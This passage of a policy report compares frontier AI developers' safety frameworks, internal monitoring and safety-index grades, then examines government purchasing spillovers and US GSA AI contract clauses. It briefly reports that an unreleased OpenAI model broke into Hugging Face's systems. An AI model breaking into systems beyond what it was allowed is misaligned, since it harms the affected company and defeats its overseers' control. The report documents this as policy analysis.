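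The policies differ most at the next level, which covers models that could help an expert create a dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI's policy calls for halting development at that point, while Anthropic would extend its existing protections to more uses. Anthropic recommends much more for the industry, including security at roughly the fourth level of RAND's scale, but says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its policy does not cover. Google DeepMind has no higher level for this danger. In April 2026 it added a lower one, for models that create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm".

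The companies also give the final decision to different people. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic leaves the decision to its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, if their case depends heavily on risks that rivals' models already pose. Google DeepMind refers only to "the appropriate governance function". An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, praised the new lower level and the tighter security but called the governance section thin.

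All three companies have a threshold for biological weapons, but a customer who knew only that would know very little about what happens when a model reaches it.

### Safeguards in use

Developers' lists of safeguards overlap heavily. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use monitoring, checks on users, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Safety cases are also spreading. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has now introduced them, along with a rule against training frontier models with live internet access.

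OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use or plan to use monitoring inside the company, but they have different triggers for it. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI-development activity and analyse them with AI, as part of its response to models that could automate research. Google DeepMind would add monitoring if a risk assessment showed that internal use was too dangerous without it.

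Lists of this kind show that developers use the same tools, but not whether one company's filter stops more attacks than another's. That takes testing, and the broadest comparison that includes such tests is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

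| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score (out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C− | D− |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | D− | C− |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | D− |
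| Mistral | – | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The spread is wide, partly because the index includes companies that have never published a framework. Only five of its nine companies are among METR's twelve.

The last two columns show that a good framework and a well-protected product don't always go together. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework, yet both did better in the "current harms" domain than Meta, which has one. That domain includes results on safety benchmarks and whether customers can remove safeguards by further training. The comparison is rough because the domain also covers privacy, past incidents and military work.

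Some of the grade changes since the previous edition are smaller than they look. The index uses the American grade scale, on which a C+ begins at 2.3, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. xAI missed a D− by 0.05. The institute also added two indicators to the current-harms domain, on safety incidents and military use, so grades in that domain are not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

Grading by panel has other weaknesses, several of which the Future of Life Institute admits. Reviewers chose their own weights within each domain, and not every reviewer graded every domain. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C came from agreement or from a B and a D. The evidence is mostly public, which makes it hard to distinguish a careless company from a secretive one. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey.

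Two of the indicators are also poor measures of safeguards. One records whether a company completed the institute's own survey. The other records whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company might decline to sign because it disagrees with the policy, yet still protect its models as well as its rivals do.

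The index and the SaferAI study also aren't independent evidence in Anthropic's favor. For the safety-frameworks domain, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, although the institute's own panel did the grading.

### Promises and conduct

The Seoul pledge to publish a framework is the easiest promise to check. Twenty companies had signed it by December 2025, four of them after the summit. Twelve of the twenty have published frameworks, which is a mediocre record for a promise that requires little more than writing a document, though the twelve include all the leading American developers.

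Promises about what a company will do in a crisis are harder to score, because companies can change them before the crisis comes. Stelling and colleagues found that some revised frameworks had become less specific or less demanding without a clear justification. The Future of Life Institute reported in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

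Anthropic has at least recorded its changes in a public changelog and said when it would still delay a model. One such case is when it has a model capable enough to automate AI research and a clear lead over every competitor. A company that rewrites a pledge in advance has not, strictly speaking, broken it, so a count of broken promises would miss what may be the most important change in these documents since 2023.

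OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the best recent test of a threshold that a company reached. In August 2026, OpenAI thought Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, at which its framework calls for a halt to development. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. Many other Astra and cyber-related projects were waiting until they could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model was at the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards, and the company began releasing it that month.

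OpenAI's pause is good evidence that a written threshold can affect what a company does, since OpenAI gave up training time. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI did what the text required, because the pause covered only part of its work and OpenAI itself decided which safeguards were good enough to end it. OpenAI also had another reason to slow down, since one of its unreleased models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told reporters, however, that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach.

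Developers can also act alike when their written policies differ. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview although its policy had no cyber threshold, and OpenAI, whose policy had one, restricted Astra's cyber functions. Sometimes the government imposes the similarity. The Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend a later model, Fable 5, within days of its public release in June 2026. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Comparisons of release decisions from that summer therefore have to separate the companies' own choices from government orders.

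Companies have also become more alike in loosening safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models. By the institute's account, they gradually reversed these bans between 2024 and 2026 and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence work, though Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A comparison of frontier safety frameworks would not show these changes, because the limits were in usage policies.

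Outside reviewers may soon provide better evidence about developers' conduct, but the reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI will cover different things. Anthropic's policy calls for a third party to review, about once a year, whether the company followed its own main procedures, not how well they worked. Such a review could find that Anthropic skipped a required report, but not that a filter doesn't work. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company began working in November 2026 with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which will evaluate its safeguards and monitoring systems directly and so could find that kind of failure.

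## When does government purchasing change what a whole industry sells?

Developers' safeguards differ enough that a customer who wants a particular one may have to insist on it. A government can do that with a purchasing rule, which directly covers only what the government buys. But a vendor may find it easier to change its product for everyone than to maintain two versions. Governments have tried to change whole markets this way for decades, with results ranging from very rapid change to almost none.

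### The tools a buyer has

The most direct tool is a specification, which states what a product must have. For example, the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on acquisition or purchase of motor vehicles by Federal Government* bars the US government from buying a vehicle for its own use unless it has the passenger safety devices that the head of the General Services Administration requires. A carmaker cannot make up for a missing device with a lower price.

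Scoring bids is a softer approach. An agency might give 10 points out of 100 for software that keeps a full record of its actions, and a vendor without that feature could still win on price. This suits an agency that wants a feature but isn't sure enough vendors can supply it.

With an eligibility certificate, officials don't have to check each purchase themselves. An assessor checks each product once, and agencies then buy from the list of products that passed. For example, *Covered Product Category*, a computer-buying guide from the US Federal Energy Management Program (FEMP), describes a presidential order that required 95% of the personal computers in federal facilities to be on the register of EPEAT, a tool for assessing the environmental effects of electronics.

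A mandatory clause goes into every contract of a given type and binds the vendor after it wins the contract. Clauses can also affect companies further down the supply chain. FEMP's guide notes that agencies often get computers through IT service companies and advises them to use "pass-through" (or flow-down) terms so that those companies buy efficient computers too.

The remaining tools work by changing what vendors and other buyers expect. A guaranteed early order gives vendors a reason to invest before private customers show interest. Exclusion threatens a vendor's sales to the government, and sometimes to government contractors as well, a threat Anthropic faced in 2026. A government's choice can also guide other buyers. A hospital, for instance, might copy a federal specification because writing its own would take months.

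### Green buildings in California

The best evidence on whether private buyers follow the government comes from construction. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) studies 735 Californian cities from 2001 to 2008. Some of these cities required new municipal buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a certificate that the non-profit US Green Building Council introduced in 1998. The paper examines whether private developers, whom these rules did not cover, also began to register more buildings for LEED.

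Cities with such rules already tended to be larger, richer and greener. Simcoe and Toffel therefore compared 26 of them with 180 cities that had similar populations and a similar share of Toyota Priuses, their proxy for residents' environmental tastes. For each year that a rule had been in force, a city had about 2.1 more private registrations than the comparison cities. The researchers call this a 30% increase over the average of 7.4 registrations per city for the whole period. Neighbouring cities with no rule of their own gained about 12% on the same measure.

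The result for the neighbours helps rule out faster permits as the explanation. A city that wants green municipal buildings may also speed up permits for green private projects, but it cannot do that in the next town. Architects and builders, however, work across city boundaries, and more of them obtained LEED qualifications both in the cities with rules and in the cities next door.

Simcoe and Toffel considered three reasons why private developers might have responded to the rules. If the rules worked by publicising LEED, the effect should have been strongest where residents already cared about the environment. If they worked by making suppliers cheaper, it should have been strongest in small markets with little competition. Neither pattern appeared. The third possibility was a deadlock, in which developers were waiting for qualified architects and builders, who were themselves waiting for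 customers. Municipal projects would have broken the deadlock by guaranteeing some work. Simcoe and Toffel couldn't test this directly, but they found that more qualified professionals led to more private registrations, and that each private registration led to about three more qualified professionals.

The evidence is weaker when Simcoe and Toffel track cities before and after they adopted a rule. The effect in those cities was still positive but no longer statistically significant. It remained significant in neighbouring cities, but professionals there had already been qualifying at a faster rate before the rules took effect, perhaps because people knew the rules were coming. The study also counted registrations rather than energy saved.

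Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their findings to markets where the government buys little, where the standard brings buyers few direct benefits, or where the technology is already mature. In the US, governments accounted for 26% of spending on maintenance and repair construction, and certified buildings earned higher rents. Governments may make up only a small share of the AI market, and AI safeguards may bring buyers few direct benefits.

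### Energy Star computers

Computers changed much faster. In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created the Energy Star label for computers and monitors that used no more than 30 watts each when idle. The technology was feasible, but manufacturers saw no demand for it. ENERGY STAR's *Product Retrospective* (2012) reports that one major manufacturer had considered low-power modes until its marketing department told the developers not to bother.

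President Clinton created federal demand for energy-efficient computers in April 1993. The White House's *Executive Order 12845* (1993) gave agencies 180 days to ensure that the personal computers, monitors and printers they bought met the Energy Star requirements. Its preamble, printed in the Federal Register (1993), called the government the world's largest buyer of computer equipment. By the end of 1994, more than 2,000 models qualified and all the major manufacturers were taking part.

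Harris, Bartholomew and colleagues, in *Using Government Purchasing Power to Reduce Equipment Standby Power*, write that participation "skyrocketed" almost overnight. They think manufacturers feared losing federal sales and losing ground with other buyers, who would probably follow the government. Harris had earlier given Berkeley Lab (2002) much the same explanation, so the two accounts are not independent, and several of the co-authors worked on federal energy programmes. The label was less than a year old when Clinton signed the order, and some manufacturers would surely have joined anyway, but there was no comparison group to show how many. Even so, manufacturers' earlier lack of interest makes the order a likely cause of the rush.

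The low cost of the change helped. The EPA told buyers that Energy Star computers cost no more than others, so manufacturers had little reason to keep making a wasteful version for other customers.

In 2001 President Bush tried a similar approach to standby power, the electricity a device uses when it is plugged in but switched off. He told agencies to buy products that used no more than one watt in this state, or as little as possible if no such product was available. Harris and colleagues estimated that the improvement typically cost manufacturers no more than $1 per device. FEMP published standby figures from manufacturers in a database, partly to make the companies compete. The database grew from 80 products at the start of 2002 to nearly 1,500 a year later. Where too few products could meet the limit, FEMP relaxed it, for example to three watts for desktop computers.

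Harris and colleagues predicted that after five years the order would save federal agencies 230 gigawatt-hours a year, and US consumers as a whole nearly 4,000. Most of the expected benefit therefore depended on manufacturers changing what they sold to everyone. But FEMP later stopped collecting its own data and relied on figures for Energy Star products. Payne, Cheung and Fisher (2014) acknowledged in *Evolution of Energy Efficiency Programs Over Time* that FEMP could then no longer tell whether the rest of the market had improved.

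Customers also don't always use the features that a purchasing rule adds to a product. Around 2012, ENERGY STAR estimated that about 25% of office desktop computers had their power-saving features switched on, compared with 95% of monitors. An AI safeguard that customers can turn off could also go unused.

### Airbags

The US government's purchase of cars with airbags was much smaller. In 1983 and 1984 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began two trials of driver airbags. It supported fitting them to 539 police cars and joined GSA in buying 5,000 Ford Tempos with airbags. The Defense Department bought another 300. GSA later ordered 1,500 more for $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags*.

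NHTSA paid to equip the first 5,000 cars, hoping this would encourage manufacturers to sell airbags to anyone who wanted them. According to *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects*, a 1984 review by Congress's audit office, GAO, NHTSA had the authority to pay for this and could also encourage fleet owners to order such cars. Ford made the system available to commercial fleets, according to its technical paper *Supplemental Driver Airbag System*.

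The purchase also produced evidence about how airbags performed on the road. Roberts (1989), in *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989*, found no severe or critical injuries in the 167 crashes he counted in which an airbag inflated. He knew of no airbag that had failed to inflate when it should have. Two had gone off in parked, empty cars, which led to design changes in both systems. Roberts did not compare these cars with similar ones that had no airbags, so his figures are better evidence of reliability than of how many injuries the airbags prevented. But the fleets had covered an estimated 315 million miles, far more than a manufacturer could drive on a test track.

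Regulation better explains why airbags spread to the whole market. In July 1984 the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, ordered that all vehicles have driver airbags or automatic seat belts by 1989, according to Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* (2004). Chrysler made driver airbags standard on six of its car lines only in 1988 (Automotive Fleet, *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags*, 1988), when a federal deadline was approaching. The government's purchase probably eased the transition by giving Ford production experience and other companies some evidence that airbags worked.

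### IPv6 and cloud security

The US government has had much less success with IPv6, the newer version of the addressing system that directs traffic across the internet. GAO (2005) found that most agencies had not begun important parts of the planning for it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies on the president's behalf, then told them to move the core of their networks to IPv6 by June 2008. Government Executive's *Agencies miss OMB deadlines for upgrading networks* (2006) reported that ten agencies still had not finished policies due that February. The Defense Department started the transition twice and stopped both times because of security concerns, according to The Register (2020).

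In 2020 OMB set a new target for at least 80% of devices on federal networks to run on IPv6 alone by the end of September 2025. HSToday's *If Not Now, When?*, written by a former technology co-chair of the federal IPv6 task force, reports that no agency had announced meeting the target by that October. It takes this as a strong sign that agencies fell well short, which is a reasonable inference but not an official count.

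IPv6 is an imperfect test of purchasing power because these deadlines were mostly about how agencies ran their own networks, but it does show what can happen when vendors doubt that a customer will insist. Agencies found that some products supported IPv6 in name but lacked features for managing the network or recording what happened on it. Vendors saw too little demand to finish the work, so agencies had to wait for them. Californian cities seem to have broken a similar deadlock with their own building projects, but here the government did not create enough demand to end it. Agencies also had little to fear from missing a deadline. Cablefax's *Feds Fail To Hit Self-Designated IPv6 Deadline* noted that the law set no penalty for missing an earlier one.

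Cloud vendors have had a stronger reason to comply with federal security rules. Since 2011, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has provided a common security assessment for cloud services. An assessor checks a service against a list of NIST controls, and once one agency has authorised the service, others can reuse the work. However, an authorised vendor does not have to sell the same product to its other customers. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, both run separate clouds for government customers. FedRAMP's effect on ordinary commercial services is also hard to measure, because the program covers the whole federal government and there is no convenient comparison group like the one in California.

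### Why some rules spread

Cost and risk explain much of the difference between these cases. A manufacturer could add a low-power mode when it next redesigned a computer, at little or no extra expense. Moving an agency to IPv6 meant replacing equipment and retraining staff, and the official in charge would get the blame if the network failed.

A rule also has little effect if the people who do the buying don't know about it. The Alliance to Save Energy, an American non-profit, spoke to 25 procurement officials about a federal energy-efficiency requirement. Only two knew it in detail and believed they were partly responsible for making sure agencies followed it. Compliant products were also missing from the government's own sales sites. The General Services Administration's site sold none in 65% of the product categories that the rule covered, and the Defense Logistics Agency's site sold none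 in 80%.

FEMP had a similar problem with standby power, as Payne and colleagues describe. It had no budget to audit purchases and at first assumed that officials would comply once they had the information. It later worked with GSA to mark qualifying products with an icon and to warn buyers about to choose something else. FEMP also began reading agencies' public solicitations and offering help when the required language was missing.

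An official also needs a practical way to tell whether a product complies. Judging whether an AI model is safe enough is harder than looking up a monitor's standby power. Even when compliance is easy to check, vendors may aim just above a fixed threshold, including some that would otherwise have done better, as Simcoe and Toffel point out. A government can also lock a market into a poor standard, which is a particular danger if companies wrote that standard to avoid stricter regulation.

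### One version, two versions or exit

Suppose a vendor earns 40 from government sales, before paying to comply with a new requirement. It can meet the requirement in the product it sells to all customers, build a separate version for the government, or stop selling to the government and give up the 40.

| Cost of changing the product for everyone | Cost of a separate government version | Result if it changes everything | Result if it builds a separate version | Best choice |
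|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 35 | 25 | Change everything |
| 60 | 15 | −20 | 25 | Separate version |
| 60 | 50 | −20 | −10 | Leave the market |

The 40 that the vendor earns determines whether it stays in the government market. Whether other customers also get the change depends on whether one version costs the vendor less than two. If the government doubled its purchases, the vendor in the second case would still build a separate version. The vendor in the third case would now stay in the government market, but it would also build a separate version.

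The cost of changing everything also depends on how other customers react. If they dislike the change, lost sales could make up most of the 60. If they like it, new sales offset some of the cost. The work might cost 20 but attract private sales worth 15, which leaves the net cost of 5 in the first row.

Other governments can also change the vendor's decision. Suppose in the third case several states copied the federal rule, and sales to them were worth another 15. The vendor would then have 55 at stake and could afford the separate version at 50.

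For AI, the cheapest option depends on the kind of safeguard. A system for recording what a model does, or for reporting security incidents, can serve every customer once the vendor has built it, so a purchasing rule that requires one could improve the product for everyone. But a contract term that lets an agency use the model for any lawful purpose might not change what other customers get, because the vendor can waive its usage policy for that agency alone.

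If a government demands a model trained to refuse less, the effect is harder to predict. The developer could protect the public from the change by making a separate version for the government, but it would have to maintain that version alongside the main one every time it released a new model. The more this costs, the more tempted the developer will be to give everyone the government's version.

Documentation may be the easiest thing to spread through purchasing. In *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) write that the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components, became a de facto requirement through a US executive order and the purchasing rules that followed. They want AI systems to carry a similar file with information about bias, energy use and data sources. The comparison is good in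 one respect, because a vendor could send the same file to every customer at almost no extra cost. However, Wasi and colleagues do not measure how far purchasing rules spread the use of software bills of materials. They also acknowledge that an AI model may behave in ways that nobody saw when certifying it.

The example leaves out a vendor's principles and its uncertainty about the future. A company may refuse a term it could afford to accept, or put off an expensive change because it expects the next administration to drop the rule.

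### A small share of sales

The US government seems to be a much smaller customer for AI developers than it was for computer makers in 1993. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. By the end of that year, Anthropic said its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $9 billion.

The full $200 million would equal about 2.2% of that run rate, but this comparison overstates the government's share. The contract lets the Pentagon spend up to that amount over several years but doesn't commit it to spending any of it. If the Pentagon spent the full amount evenly over two years, it would pay Anthropic $100 million a year, or about 1.1% of the run rate. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing a source, that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. A payment of $100 million a year would be about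 0.15% of that.

These figures cover one contract, and Anthropic may have earned more from other government customers. But it would have needed about $2.3 billion a year from governments at the end of 2025 to match their 26% share of building maintenance and repair.

If revenue were the only consideration, an AI developer could therefore easily turn down a government contract that came with an expensive requirement. Yet developers have competed hard for government business. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1, presumably because they expected some benefit beyond that year's income.

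One likely benefit is future sales, since an agency that builds its work around a model may later pay full price. Another is reputation. A bank may see a Pentagon contract as a sign that a vendor takes security seriously, and may worry if the vendor loses it. Harris and colleagues thought the same effect had motivated computer makers, but nobody has shown how strong it is for AI.

Government contractors can also extend the government's influence well beyond its own spending. Suppose a defence company spends ten times as much on a model for its ordinary business as for its government work. If a rule bars the model from government work, the company may stop using it altogether to avoid running two systems. The vendor then loses eleven times the revenue that the rule directly affected.

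As with airbags, some of the government's influence comes from powers other than purchasing. The government that buys a model can also regulate its developer or order the developer to suspend a release, as it did with Fable 5 in June 2026. A vendor may therefore accept an unwelcome contract term partly to stay on good terms with officials.

A small buyer can still produce useful evidence. The government learned a lot about airbags from fewer than 7,500 cars. An agency could similarly publish how often a model's filters missed dangerous requests or blocked legitimate work. Other customers could use those results even if the agency made up a tiny part of the vendor's sales.

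Competition among vendors also helps a small buyer. The government needed only Ford to supply it with airbag-equipped cars, and an agency that wants an AI contract term may need only one capable developer to accept it. Four companies hold similar Pentagon contracts, so a developer that refuses a term has to consider whether the other three will accept it. That pressure can lead developers to adopt a stronger safeguard or to give one up.

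## What do the US government's purchasing rules for AI require?

The White House instructs US agencies on what AI to buy, and the General Services Administration (GSA) writes terms that vendors have to sign. The White House's instructions deal mainly with where a model comes from, how easily an agency can change vendors and whether the model's answers are politically neutral, rather than with the catastrophic misuse that frontier safety frameworks cover. The first version of GSA's clause, from March 2026, would have overridden vendors' usage policies, but by September the clause was mostly about data.

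### Instructions to agencies

OMB issued memorandum M-25-22, on buying AI efficiently, in April 2025. It instructs agencies and affects vendors through the contract terms those agencies write. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first draft of the clause, cites the memo when it defines "American" AI systems as those developed and produced in the United States. Legal 500 also connects the memo to the clause's rules against vendor lock-in, where a customer cannot easily move its data and work to another supplier. Those rules require a vendor to let an agency export its data in a format that other systems can read.

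President Trump's Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) quotes both from OMB's December 2025 memo on implementing the order. Under the truth-seeking principle, a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under the neutrality principle, developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. That exception seems to let developers keep such judgements if they disclose them.

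The December memo mostly requires vendors to disclose information. Agencies must get enough from a vendor to determine whether its model follows the principles, according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025). The memo covers existing contracts as well as new ones. Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies.

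These principles are easy to apply to some questions. If an official asks whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, a truthful model can report that economists disagree. The principles are harder to apply when a model refuses to write a speech because its developer's policy treats the argument as hateful. The developer would call the refusal a safeguard, while an official might call it an ideological judgement. The principles do not settle who is right, and GSA had to write contract terms for vendors whose models refuse such requests.

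### Three versions of GSA's clause

GSA published the first draft of clause 552.239-7001 on 6 March 2026, soon after the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over a contract term allowing any lawful use. It planned to add the clause to Schedule contracts in a routine update and gave the public two weeks to comment. After industry asked for more time, GSA extended the deadline to 3 April and took the clause out of that update. It published a heavily revised draft on 17 June, took comments until 3 August, and issued the final clause on 28 September.

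The table compares the three versions. The June column is based mainly on *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), a comparison by lawyers at Jenner & Block. The September column is based on Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* and MeriTalk.

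| Provision | March draft | June draft | September clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that a vendor supplies or uses under a Schedule contract | Any GSA contract in which a language model processes government data, with exceptions for incidental uses | Purchases in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
| Licence | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes and scope of the contract or order | A licence to use the model; no report that the March wording returned |
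| Refusals based on vendor policy | Ban, but no duty to retrain the model | No ban | No report that the ban returned |
| Foreign components | Ban | Preference for US-controlled models; incidental foreign components allowed if they carry no risk of foreign control | Preference for US systems protected from foreign control |
| Disclosure of changes made for other rules | Changes made for "non-U.S. federal government or commercial" frameworks | Changes made for "non-US federal government" laws or policies | Changes made at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements |
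| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles | Duty to ensure that the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Government testing | At any time, with benchmarks that the government may keep secret | The same, but the government must reveal benchmarks if it penalises a vendor for bias | Automated tests of bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content" |
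| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |
| Flow-down | Main contractor responsible for every AI provider's compliance | Separate clauses for developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that do certain AI work and handle government data |
| Precedence | Clause overrides conflicting vendor terms | The same | The same, but the clause does not displace applicable law or other mandatory clauses |

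### Any lawful use and the ban on refusals

The March licence would have affected vendors' usage policies most. For example, an immigration agency might order a chatbot to summarise public comments on a proposed rule, then a year later want to use the same model to flag suspicious social media posts by visa applicants. The March draft would have allowed this as long as it was lawful, even if the vendor's usage policy forbade it.

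Under the June draft, the new task would have fallen outside the original order. The agency would have needed to change the order or place another one, and the vendor could have declined. The June licence also covered only commercially available features, so an agency could not have used it to demand a special version that refused fewer requests.

Even under the narrower licence, the contract takes precedence over the vendor's usage policy. If the agency had ordered the social media screening from the start and the vendor had accepted, the clause would have overridden a conflicting line in the policy. The vendor is protected because it sees the task before signing, but a developer that sells through another company may not get that chance.

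Under the March draft, the ban on refusals did not require a vendor to retrain a model or alter its weights. If a vendor's own policy led a filter to block a mine-safety inspector's questions about explosives, the vendor might have had to switch the filter off, but it could probably have kept a refusal that came from the model's training. This distinction would have been hard to enforce because an inspector sees only that the model declined, not whether a filter or training was responsible.

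The March draft also let an agency and a vendor revise the paragraph containing both terms for a single order, so a vendor with enough bargaining power could have negotiated to restore its limits. In June, GSA removed this flexibility and the two terms that developers had most reason to renegotiate.

Neither term seems to be in the final clause. Legal 500 mentions a licence to use the model but does not describe its scope, and FedScoop's account of the changes since June mentions neither the any-lawful-purpose wording nor the ban. Both terms had drawn strong objections in March, so someone would very likely have noticed if GSA had restored them. This evidence is indirect, so a vendor should check the licence in paragraph (e) before signing.

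### What remains of the neutrality duty

GSA relaxed most of the clause in June but made the neutrality duty stricter. A contractor would have had to "ensure" that the model followed the unbiased AI principles, rather than make commercial efforts to do so. The June draft also listed ways a vendor might introduce bias, including through its choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request).

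Pullin and colleagues warned that the neutrality rule could cause trouble for contractors whose suppliers build content moderation into their models. They advised contractors to record cases in which a model declined a request relevant to government work. The rule could therefore have discouraged refusals even after GSA dropped its explicit ban on them.

GSA removed most of this in September. Vendors must now use reasonable efforts to make a model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. This duty is closer to ordinary product quality than to political neutrality, and it is more realistic for a company that builds its product on another developer's model.

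Vendors must still provide documents and testing methods related to the unbiased AI principles on request (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). The government can also test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she did not know exactly what the phrase meant. She supported testing for bias but worried that officials could use the wording to reject vendors whose content they disliked.

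That worry is reasonable because the government can suspend a model at any time. But most customers can stop using a product they dislike, so the larger risk for a vendor may be termination for cause, where the government ends a contract because the vendor broke it. The vendor may then owe the cost of removing the system. The March draft set no limit on this cost, but the final clause caps it at 25% of the affected order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order.

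The December memo and the executive order still apply to agencies. GSA can soften its own clause, but it cannot exempt an agency from the president's instruction to buy only models that follow the principles, so an agency may still ask a vendor about neutrality or write a stricter term into its own contract.

### Terms that raise safeguards

Several terms give the government earlier warning of safety problems. One requires a contractor to tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's guardrails, makes its answers more biased or degrades its performance. For example, the contractor would have to report a new version that was much more likely to write malicious code. The clause does not forbid the change, but the agency could respond by suspending the model or limiting who uses it.

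Contractors must also give 30 days' notice before they add or replace a model. If the developer withdraws a model, the contractor must tell the government within five business days of learning about it and make its best efforts to provide access to the replacement. The March draft was more specific about evaluation. It would have required contractors to make reasonable efforts to let the government try a new major version for 30 days, and a minor version for 15, before the old one was removed. That would have helped agencies find out whether the new model refused different requests.

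These duties depend on information the contractor may not have. A small company that sells a tool based on Claude or ChatGPT learns about changes from the developer, which may not announce that a guardrail has become weaker. Legal 500 advises contractors to require the necessary notices in their agreements with suppliers.

The oversight terms became less demanding in September. The March draft required the system to report which model handled a request and why, what data it retrieved and which sources it used, with direct links. Under the final clause, a system that works through several steps must summarize the steps it records, but the vendor does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning. An official could learn from the summary that a model had searched the wrong database, but perhaps not why.

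Even the broad March draft did not require a frontier safety framework, a capability threshold or a test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. It let the government ask for system cards and similar documents only if they already existed, so a vendor could have met the terms with a model that nobody had tested for dangerous capabilities.

### Terms that protect data

Most of the final clause protects information. The government owns what its staff put into the model and what comes out, and the vendor needs permission to use either to improve its models. The vendor must also keep this material separate from other customers' data and delete it when the contract ends. Legal 500 notes that deletion extends to backups and to the weights of any model fine-tuned for the government.

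The least familiar of these terms covers what a vendor could learn from how officials use a model, even if it never reads their prompts. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, explained the problem in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition* (Tillipman, 2026). A vendor that promises not to train on a customer's data may still analyse when people use the system, which features they use and which tasks they abandon. A sudden rise in activity at one agency, for instance, could reveal an investigation or a future purchase.

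The June draft tried to protect this "government usage context" but did not define it. Tillipman pointed out that the contractor would decide first whether a record was covered, and that nothing required it to document the decision. By the time the government asked, the contractor might already have reused or deleted the record.

The final clause defines usage context as one or more records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its non-public activities. An hourly count of the words a model processed for one counter-terrorism office might meet this definition, though a total across thousands of customers probably would not.

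Data protection can also conflict with safeguards against misuse. Developers monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, and their staff may need to read flagged conversations. The March draft allowed staff to see government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident, and the June draft restricted human access too. The final clause lets companies that provide security and support see the data as far as the contract requires. A developer could argue that this includes checking whether a government employee is using the model to write malware, but an agency with secrets to protect might disagree.

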